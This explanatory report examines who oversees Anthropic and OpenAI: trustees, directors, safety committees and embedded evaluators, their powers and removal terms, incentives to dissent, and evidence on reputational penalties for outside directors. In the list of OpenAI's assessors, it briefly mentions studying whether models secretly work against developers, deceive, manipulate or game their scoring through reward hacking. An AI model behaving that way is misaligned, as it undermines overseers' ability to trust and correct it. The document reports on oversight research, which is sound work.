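# Who Will Serve as an Independent Overseer of a Frontier AI Lab

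## What does an independent overseer of an AI lab do, and why might a good candidate refuse?

An independent overseer of a frontier AI lab is a person outside the lab's management whose job is to check its conduct. A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some overseers sit on the lab's board or elect its members. Others work in the company's offices and test its models.

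Labs promised more of this oversight in the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets a few outsiders look and report their conclusions. Everyone else then depends on who agrees to do the job and whether they speak up when they find something wrong.

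### The kinds of overseer

Terms differ from company to company. These are the usual ones.

| Overseer | Who appoints | What the overseer can see | What the overseer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside director | Shareholders, or a body with special voting stock | Board papers, and what managers and auditors supply | Almost anything with a board majority; nothing alone |
| Trustee | At Anthropic, the existing trustees | Notice of certain major steps, and what leadership shares when it wants advice | Nothing directly; trustees can replace directors |
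| Board safety committee member | The full board, from its own members | Safety reports and test results that the committee asks for | Whatever the board has delegated, such as a release |
| Embedded evaluator | The lab, by contract with the evaluator's employer | Models, internal tools, documents and staff, within an agreed scope | Nothing; the evaluator can publish |
| Auditor | The company, usually through a board committee | Records that a written standard covers | Nothing directly; the auditor can refuse a clean opinion |
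| Advisory board member | Management | What management chooses to show | Nothing; the member can advise or resign |

*Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* (Srinivasan, 2005) reserves the term "outside director" for board members who have no other relationship with the company. Someone with a consulting contract or a relative in management is "affiliated", or grey. More loosely, the term covers any director who is not an employee. A board can dismiss the chief executive, but each director has only one vote and relies on managers and auditors for information, so Srinivasan doubts that directors can always detect fraud. In October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, one of them vacant, and the chief executive normally broke ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Under that rule, three directors who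 objected to something would normally have lost to the chief executive and the other two.

Trustees oversee a lab less directly. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested members elect a majority of the company's board. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, explains that the stock giving them this right has no economic value, and that they also advise leadership on major decisions. The company must warn them before certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, loops adds. They can't veto the step, so they would have to act through the directors they elected. By Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

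A safety committee is a group of directors whom the board assigns to oversee safety. The nearest model is the audit committee. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, including at least one financial expert. A safety committee, by contrast, generally gets its powers from the board, which can usually revoke them.

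Embedded evaluators see much more. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers about the removal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worse terms for their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's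 Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's report, and their contract let Anthropic block the whole review, although it cut nothing.

OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six stays for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level"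 access Altman had promised.

An auditor in the strict sense checks a company against a written standard, as accountants check accounts against accounting principles. AI labs do not yet have such a standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report, so for now auditors and evaluators do nearly the same job.

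Advisory board members have the least power. Google closed an outside AI ethics council in 2019, one week after announcing it. Nine of the eleven members of a similar board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them.

Few of these jobs give an overseer both access to information and the power to act on it. Evaluators who can read the training data cannot halt a training run. Some directors could, but most of what they know comes from management's reports.

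### What "independent" means

People use the word for at least three different things, and an overseer can have one without the others.

The most familiar kind of independence is having no financial stake. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits that standard poorly. Anthropic pays for the work, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc reports. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither source existed yet. The prospect of a future gain can also be a stake. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it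 down. An evaluator more interested in selling would have had a reason to please OpenAI. A trustee who hoped for a job at the company they oversee would have a similar reason, and one of Anthropic's trustees did leave the trust in August 2026 to become an executive at Anthropic.

Personal ties are a separate issue. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. The comparison is fair but limited, because accountancy is large enough to provide an auditor without personal ties for almost any audit, while far fewer people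 know how to test a frontier model.

Independence also requires freedom from the fear of dismissal. An evaluator who owns no shares in the lab and has no friends there may still go quiet if the lab can end the contract next month. Another of Gyges's complaints is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Trustees are more secure, at least on the public terms, because they choose their own successors and management has no vote. But they serve only a year at a time, so a trustee who annoys the others may not stay long.

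### Whether to take the job

The acceptance decision is a candidate's choice whether to take an oversight job. It comes down to a comparison, and the candidate says yes when

pay + prestige + influence > time + *p* × (legal loss + reputational loss + strain)

where *p* is the chance of a crisis during the term and every other entry is what that item is worth to this particular candidate, in dollars or any other common unit. "Influence" means the value the candidate places on being able to affect what the lab does.

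Suppose a hypothetical candidate values the job's pay at $300,000 a year, its prestige at $50,000 and its influence at $50,000, and counts the time it takes as a cost of $150,000. Leaving crises aside, the job is worth $250,000 a year to the candidate. If a crisis would cost the candidate $1 million in all, they should accept the job if the chance of a crisis is below 25%.

Pay may not be the main reason to accept a board seat. Srinivasan cites a 1989 survey by Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver in which directors ranked the personal benefits of board service. The opportunity to learn came first, followed by seeing new businesses, making useful contacts, contributing to society and, last, compensation. Survey answers about money deserve some doubt, but this ranking is plausible for people who are already rich. As for the risks, Srinivasan's study of companies that had to restate their accounts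 found that courts and regulators rarely penalized outside directors but that directors commonly lost board seats, so a sensible candidate would worry more about reputation than lawsuits.

A good candidate has more at stake on nearly every entry on the right. An expert's time is expensive, and a respected person has more reputation to lose. Influence could decide whether a candidate accepts, because a person who cares about AI risk may value it very highly, but a job without power offers little of it. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of OpenAI's pilot unacceptable, and people with that background are an obvious source of evaluators.

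A candidate's estimate of *p* also affects whether they accept. The job will attract people who think a crisis is unlikely and put off people who expect one, so those who accept may be less worried about the lab than those who refuse. The opposite could also happen, if the people who most fear a disaster also most want to be in a position to prevent it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the overseer is allowed to do.

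Reputational loss enters the comparison only if somebody tracks performance, and economists have argued that the labour market does. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that a manager's future pay and prospects depend on past performance, so the labour market disciplines managers even when their employer does not. In 1983 Fama and Michael Jensen applied the idea to outside directors. As Srinivasan summarises it, directors use their seats to show that they are expert monitors, and they gain seats if they monitor well and lose them if they visibly fail, a process called "ex post settling up". Anticipating this gives directors a reason to be diligent, but monitoring takes time and skill, which gives them a reason to shirk. Srinivasan's results fit the theory but cannot rule out that some directors simply chose to leave. The theory also depends on who does the hiring, because a record of standing up to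 management should help a director when shareholders fill board seats but may hurt when chief executives do. Embedded evaluators have very few potential clients, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether to speak up

The dissent decision comes later. An overseer has found a problem and must choose whether to oppose management on the record (by vote, report, resignation or disclosure) or to stay silent. Speaking is worthwhile for the overseer when

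*q* × value of the change + penalty avoided > personal cost of speaking

where *q* is the chance that dissent changes the outcome. The "penalty avoided" is the later blame that the overseer escapes by having spoken, and the personal cost includes the post itself, future invitations, friendships and a good deal of unpleasantness.

The chance *q* depends heavily on the job. It is close to one for a director who holds the deciding vote, but may be close to zero for a director who stands alone against six colleagues and has to persuade some of them. Evaluators cannot vote, so their *q* depends on whether readers, regulators or the board act on what they publish. Redactions lower it, because an alarming conclusion is easier to dismiss without its evidence.

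Dissent spares the overseer a penalty only if the trouble later becomes public and the overseer can prove they objected. A line in the minutes or a resignation letter provides that proof, unlike a private word with the chief executive. An overseer can therefore have good reason to dissent purely for self-protection, even when *q* is zero, but such dissent tends to come late and change nothing.

The value in the formula is also the value the overseer personally assigns. If a dangerous release would harm millions of people, stopping it would benefit the public greatly, but the overseer weighs that benefit only as much as he or she cares about it, and bears all the negative consequences of speaking out.

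Higher pay can make the seat much easier to fill but make the overseer less likely to speak up. Suppose the lab in the earlier example doubles the fee from 300 to 600. The job is now worth 550 before any crisis, and the candidate will accept any crisis risk below 55%, up from 25%. Suppose the same person then finds a problem, gives dissent a 10% chance of working, values the resulting change at 2,000 and expects speaking up to avoid a penalty of 150. Speaking up is worth 350 (10% of 2,000, plus 150). If it would cost exactly one year's fee, the overseer speaks up at the old fee of 300 but stays silent at the new fee of 600.

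Prestige works in the same way, since dismissal takes away whatever made the job worth having. Equity is worse, because an adverse finding can cut its value even if the overseer keeps the post. A reader commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic*, an essay by a researcher who was joining the company's staff, similarly argued that anyone whose job is to evaluate a model should not stand to lose huge sums by finding it unsafe. Insurance that covers an overseer's losses in a crisis regardless of their conduct makes the job more acceptable, but it also weakens the incentive to speak up, because the overseer loses less by staying silent.

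Pay discourages dissent when an overseer can lose it by objecting. A fee that the lab must pay for the whole term, even if it dismisses the overseer, would attract candidates just as well without this effect. Real power over releases would make candidates more willing to take the job, because their influence would be worth more to them, and more willing to object later, because their objections would be more likely to succeed.

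## Who oversees Anthropic and OpenAI now, and who can remove them?

How freely an overseer can object depends partly on who can dismiss them. At Anthropic, a small trust can dismiss most of the board, and the founders can dismiss the rest. At OpenAI, a charitable foundation can dismiss the whole board, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on that board. Outside evaluators at both companies work under agreements with the company they evaluate.

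### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic has been publicly listed since November 19, 2026. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its seven-seat board includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs it. Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital holds a third seat. Preferred shareholders elected her before the listing.

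The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four seats. When loops listed the directors in early October, the trust's choices were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, resigned. While it stayed empty, the trust's choices were three of the six directors, one short of a majority.

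Hastings is the lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither committee member is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan has experience deciding whether a risky product is ready for the public. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines.

The trust has places for five trustees, and four were filled in late October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names them:

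- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security

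The vacant seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who left the trust in August for a job at Anthropic.

Anthropic describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four cover the last three fields well, but none has made a career in AI safety. In a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The gap would matter most in a dispute over technical evidence, where the trustees would have to rely on Anthropic's managers or on evaluators such as METR.

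### How the trust elects and removes directors

The sitting trustees fill each one-year term by a vote among themselves. They appointed Bernanke in July 2026, and Anthropic says trustees hold no equity in the company. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the whole design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped choose the original trustees, which Frazier thinks could either help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

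The trustees act through a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with regulators before selling shares to the public, the share generally lets the trust elect and remove the "Class T directors", who fill four of the seven board seats. Other shareholders cannot vote on those four seats. The trust has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and its share has no expiry date.

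If the trustees learned that management was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they could advise against the release but not forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the S-1 denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. If management persisted despite their advice, the trustees could urge the directors they had elected to oppose the release, and replace any who refused. A board majority could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. All this takes time, so the trustees would need to hear of the plan early. It is also unclear whether a release has to go to the board at all. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on such a question.

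The trustees can also lose their power. When Anthropic set up the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under the charter in force in October, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, so loops inferred that any way around the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

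Employees other than the founders get a special stock, Class E, which has no economic value and carries votes only on certain matters. The chief executive therefore can't overrule the trustees alone, which gives them some protection. But employees may not be neutral in a dispute between overseers and management. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's staff revolted against the board that dismissed Sam Altman.

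### What the founders' vote covers

Anthropic has seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. They jointly control one share of Class F stock through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and issuing more stock does not dilute that percentage. Public shareholders hold the other 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders when the founders agree.

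The founders' 50.1% of the vote lets them fill the three seats outside the trust's control and decide whether shareholder proposals pass, but it gives them no say in electing the trust's four directors. Under Delaware law, only the class of stock that elected a director can remove that director without cause. The founders therefore can't remove Hastings or Narasimhan for disagreeing with them, though they could remove a dissenter from one of the other three seats.

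No founder can cast the share's votes alone. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears if the LLC has two or fewer founders as members for 90 days in a row.

KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Shareholders can usually replace only about a third of such a board in a year, and under Delaware law they can normally remove a director mid-term only for cause. These terms would protect directors whether or not they ever object to management.

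Management also has a say in who gets proposed for the board. Nasdaq requires independent directors to select or recommend a company's nominees, but it exempts "controlled companies", where a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects a majority of its board, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The trust exists to keep the board independent of management, yet its power to elect directors allows the president to help pick candidates.

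### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of it but can appoint and remove all of its directors. The foundation has no shareholders, and its existing directors choose new ones. At the time of the change, the foundation's directors included Bret Taylor, a software executive who chaired the board; Altman; Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

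The weakness of this arrangement is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so a foundation director who wanted to dismiss that board would largely be asking colleagues to dismiss themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

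That settlement came from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both supervise charities, and both set conditions before they let the restructuring go ahead. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, published hers in October 2025:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns.
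- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and see what its directors see.
- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

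Kolter chairs the committee and serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline for a second separate director. He also attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He is a rare overseer with deep technical knowledge. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, partly while working at OpenAI, and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees.

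Under OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee's main power is to require changes to safety procedures, up to halting a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no power as direct as this.

Altman still ordinarily decides whether an OpenAI model is safe enough to release. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a group of employees assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. To stop a release, the committee would have to overrule that decision, and its members owe their seats to a foundation board on which many people also have duties to the company. Outsiders would struggle to learn how often the committee does so because, as Aprill points out, companies don't have to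 disclose much about their governance.

### Labs that one person controls

Directors at other AI companies can be far easier to remove. Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly 60% of the votes at Meta, through shares that carry ten votes each, and can elect or remove every director. Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in 2026. An outside director at either company can argue with the controlling shareholder or resign in protest, but cannot defeat him in a vote he is determined to win.

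Unequal voting stock is not unusual. Lichtenberg cites a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic differs because its founders' special share leaves the choice of most directors to someone else.

### METR at Anthropic

Evaluators have no votes, so their influence depends on what they can see and publish. The six METR staff at Anthropic have the most access and the strongest rights to publish. The company can redact their reports but not veto them. Anthropic says its other evaluators, which include Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

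When Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September, he cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, because their authority comes from the law. METR has no such legal backing, which is why Gyges objects that METR's authority can be revoked.

METR's report of November 5, 2026, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, was an early test of the arrangement. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, starting a month before Amodei's public promise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews with staff, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly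 to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence includes scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4.

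Readers cannot see most of the evidence that persuaded METR, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic said that it was trying to keep back confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also described all the redactions that mattered to its conclusions, though it noted that some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. It cautioned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

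Anthropic's stated reason is believable, since details of how a lab speeds up its research would help its rivals. But a right to remove anything non-public is broad, even if the company means to use it sparingly. Readers must then trust METR's judgement on the points where they would most like to check it.

METR disagreed with Anthropic in public despite the redactions. On the same day, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after reading a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This is the clearest evidence so far that an embedded evaluator can contradict its host, although the disagreement was mild and nobody yet knows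 what would happen if a finding threatened a major release.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. Depending on the assessment, its assessors can get unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, calls the four organisations good choices but also thinks that Altman had promised more. Each has a defined task:

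- **Apollo Research** is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.
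- **Transluce** is reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model games its scoring.
- **Goodfire** is analysing the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work. The description fits because people whose main readers are the company's engineers are closer to consultants than to overseers.

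Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. Apollo will issue two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it very important.

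A more restrictive rule lets Apollo report what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, and no document recorded the warning, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, but it can also exclude testimony that inspectors often depend on.

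OpenAI has procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication while a problem is dealt with. The pilots are also short, so instead of dismissing an assessor it disliked, OpenAI could choose not to invite them back.

### Who appoints and who removes

The table covers the overseers with a formal role at the two companies.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who can remove | Power | Right to publish |
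|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | The sitting trustees | The other trustees, by not re-electing them after a year; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors; advise management | No duty to publish in the company's charter |
| Anthropic's trust-elected directors | The trust | The trust | A board majority when all four seats are filled | None individually; board business is confidential |
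| Anthropic's other three directors | Stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote | The same stockholders | One vote each on the board | None individually |
| OpenAI Foundation directors | The foundation's board | The foundation's board | Appoint and remove all the company's directors | None individually |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | The foundation's board | Require safety measures, up to halting a release | No general duty to publish its decisions |
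| METR at Anthropic | METR picks the staff, by agreement with Anthropic | Anthropic, by ending the access | None over decisions | Yes, without a veto; Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo picks the staff, by agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI, by not renewing after four months | None over decisions | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using interviews |
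| METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Each organisation, by agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI, by not renewing | None over decisions | Yes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

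## What happens to outside directors after their company fails?

When a company fails, its outside directors may lose not only their posts but also seats on other boards, invitations to join new ones and the support of shareholders. These losses make up the reputational penalty, which economists have measured mainly at listed American companies after bankruptcies, false accounts and frauds. They find real losses after the worst failures, but small losses or none after many others.

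### The seat at the failed company

Boards turn over faster after bankruptcy than after any other failure. Srinivasan cites a 1990 study by Stuart Gilson in which only 46% of directors kept their seats through a bankruptcy reorganization. The directors who left held 33% fewer seats on other boards three years later. But creditors often gain control of a bankrupt company, and they may want new directors even if the old ones did their job well.

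Srinivasan's own study has better comparison groups. It covers 409 companies that restated their earnings between 1997 and 2001, meaning they corrected profits they had already published. Most of the corrections lowered profits, which suggests that those companies had inflated their results. Others raised profits, and some were technical, caused by routine events such as a new accounting rule. Srinivasan also matched each company that restated its profits downward with one in the same industry that had performed about as well but had not restated.

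| Group | Companies | Outside directors | Left within three years | Average seats on other boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated profits downward | 264 | 1,272 | 48% | Fell from 1.28 to 0.97 |
| Matched companies, no restatement | 264 | – | 33% | Fell about half as much |
| Restated profits upward | 69 | 332 | 28% | Fell from 1.35 to 1.29, which could be chance |
| Technical restatement | 76 | 412 | 19% | No significant change |

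A third of directors also left the matched companies, which had performed badly but had not restated, so the restatement explains only about 15 points of the 48% turnover. Chief executive changes could account for some of those 15 points, since restating companies replaced their chief executives more often and directors tend to leave when a chief executive does. Srinivasan compared 51 pairs in which both companies had changed chief executive, and the restating companies still lost more directors.

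Lawsuits have less effect than restatements on whether outside directors stay. A restatement is the company's own admission of error, whereas shareholders can bring a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many investors, on an allegation alone. Fich and Shivdasani, in *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, found no unusual turnover of outside directors at companies facing fraud suits. Jason Schloetzer, an accounting scholar, studied 113 such companies and found that 83.2% of outside directors were still on the board three years after the suit, according to the Conference Board's *Corporate Misconduct Can Cost Outside Directors Seats on Other Boards* (2010). About 17% had left, compared with 19% after the harmless technical restatements in Srinivasan's study.

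Brochet and Srinivasan compared 805 companies that shareholders sued between 1996 and 2010 with 805 others that faced a similar risk of litigation. Each group had 5,461 independent directors. *Accountability of Independent Directors* (Traficanti, 2014), a summary of their work, reports that plaintiffs named 11% of the independent directors at the sued companies as defendants. Directors of sued companies were more likely to lose their seats than those at the other companies, especially if plaintiffs had named them.

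However, being named in a lawsuit is a poor measure of a director's fault. The D&O Diary (2013), a blog about directors' liability, reports that an earlier draft of Brochet and Srinivasan's paper found that suits naming more independent directors settled faster and for larger sums. The two researchers suspected that plaintiffs sometimes named directors to get a bigger settlement.

### Seats on other boards

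Directors may be relieved to leave the board of a disgraced company. Losing seats on other boards is better evidence of a damaged reputation, because those companies had no scandal of their own to address.

Fich and Shivdasani found that directors of companies accused of fraud kept their seats at the accused company about as often as usual, but held significantly fewer seats on other boards afterward. The decline was larger when the allegations were more serious and when the director had more responsibility for preventing fraud. Other companies were more likely to lose these directors if they had stronger governance, and their market value tended to rise when the directors left.

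In Schloetzer's study, the average number of other board seats fell by half, from 0.95 in the year before the suit to 0.47 three years after it. These figures have no comparison group, so some of the fall may reflect ordinary reasons for giving up seats, such as age and workload. In Srinivasan's data, directors of matched companies with no scandal lost half as many other seats as directors of restating companies. Schloetzer also reports that 96.3% of directors with one other seat lost it, and that 79.2% of those with two lost both. Given those losses, an average of 0.47 seems too high unless other directors were gaining seats.

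Whether a director keeps a seat on another company's board also depends on that company's circumstances. *Damaged Goods* (Cowen and Marcel, 2011) traced what happened to directors after 63 accounting frauds. *Why do some boards hang on to compromised directors?* (Fradera, 2011) reports that other boards dismissed these directors from an average of 28% of their remaining seats. Boards were most willing to dismiss them when many financial analysts and rating agencies were watching. Boards with a moderate number of connections to other directors dismissed them more readily than boards with very many or few.

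Helland (2006), in *Reputational Penalties and the Merits of Class-Action Securities Litigation*, found that directors of companies accused of fraud generally went on to hold more board positions. The study found a penalty only in the quarter of cases with the largest settlements and in cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This may be because many class actions are weak and other companies can tell serious accusations from routine ones.

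The backdating scandal of 2006 and 2007 is harder to explain in this way. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Some companies pretended to have granted options on an earlier day, when the price was lower, which gave their executives a hidden profit. Ertimur, Ferri and Maber, in *Reputation Penalties for Poor Monitoring of Executive Pay*, studied about 180 companies that announced investigations into the practice. Their outside directors lost no more seats at other companies than directors with no connection to backdating. Shareholders at those other companies withheld 5.8% of votes from them, compared with 4.9% for unconnected directors, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for other characteristics. Even directors involved in the most severe cases suffered no measurable penalty at other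 companies. Perhaps investors saw lax control of pay as a weaker sign of a bad director than false accounts, although backdating usually made the accounts false too.

Srinivasan's numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much directors lose in fees after a serious failure. Directors of companies that restated downward lost an average of 0.31 other seats each, and about half of that loss would probably have happened anyway. Adding the other half to the extra 15% chance of losing the seat at the failed company gives a total loss of about 0.3 of a seat for the average director. At $300,000 a seat, the fee in the earlier example of a hypothetical candidate, that is $90,000 a year, or $450,000 over five years. This is less than half of the $1 million that the example assumed a crisis would cost in total. The estimate is an average, so it doesn't show the few directors who lose everything, and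 it doesn't include embarrassment.

A company's failure can also hurt directors who never served there. Hshieh (2018) found that directors whose only link to a bankrupt company was through a fellow director became 9 percentage points less likely to win a new board seat. Shakya (2023), in *Reputational Spillovers between Board Directors*, found similar damage to directors who shared a committee with an audit committee member of a company facing a fraud suit. A director's existing boards therefore have some reason to object to their joining a risky company.

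### Who takes the blame

Directors on the committee responsible for the problem are blamed most. In Srinivasan's study, audit committee members were on average no more likely to leave the restating company than other outside directors, but they were more likely to leave when the restatement was severe. They also lost more seats on other boards. When a restatement covered six more quarters, audit committee members lost a further 0.36 of a seat each, compared with 0.18 for other outside directors. Financial experts lost more seats than non-experts, as did directors who had sold the company's shares while its accounts were wrong. Directors who were chief executives of other listed companies lost fewer.

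In the backdating cases, shareholders blamed some directors more than others. Shareholders in American board elections usually show disapproval by withholding their votes. Ertimur and colleagues found that they withheld 9.8% of votes from directors of backdating companies, twice the 4.9% at other companies. Members of the compensation committee, which approves executives' pay, lost the most support. Those who served on it during the backdating lost about 10 percentage points, and those who joined it later lost 5 or 6. Other directors lost 2 or 3. When RiskMetrics, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, recommended opposing a director over backdating, shareholders withheld 31% of votes on average. Only about one in ten of these directors lost the support of a majority.

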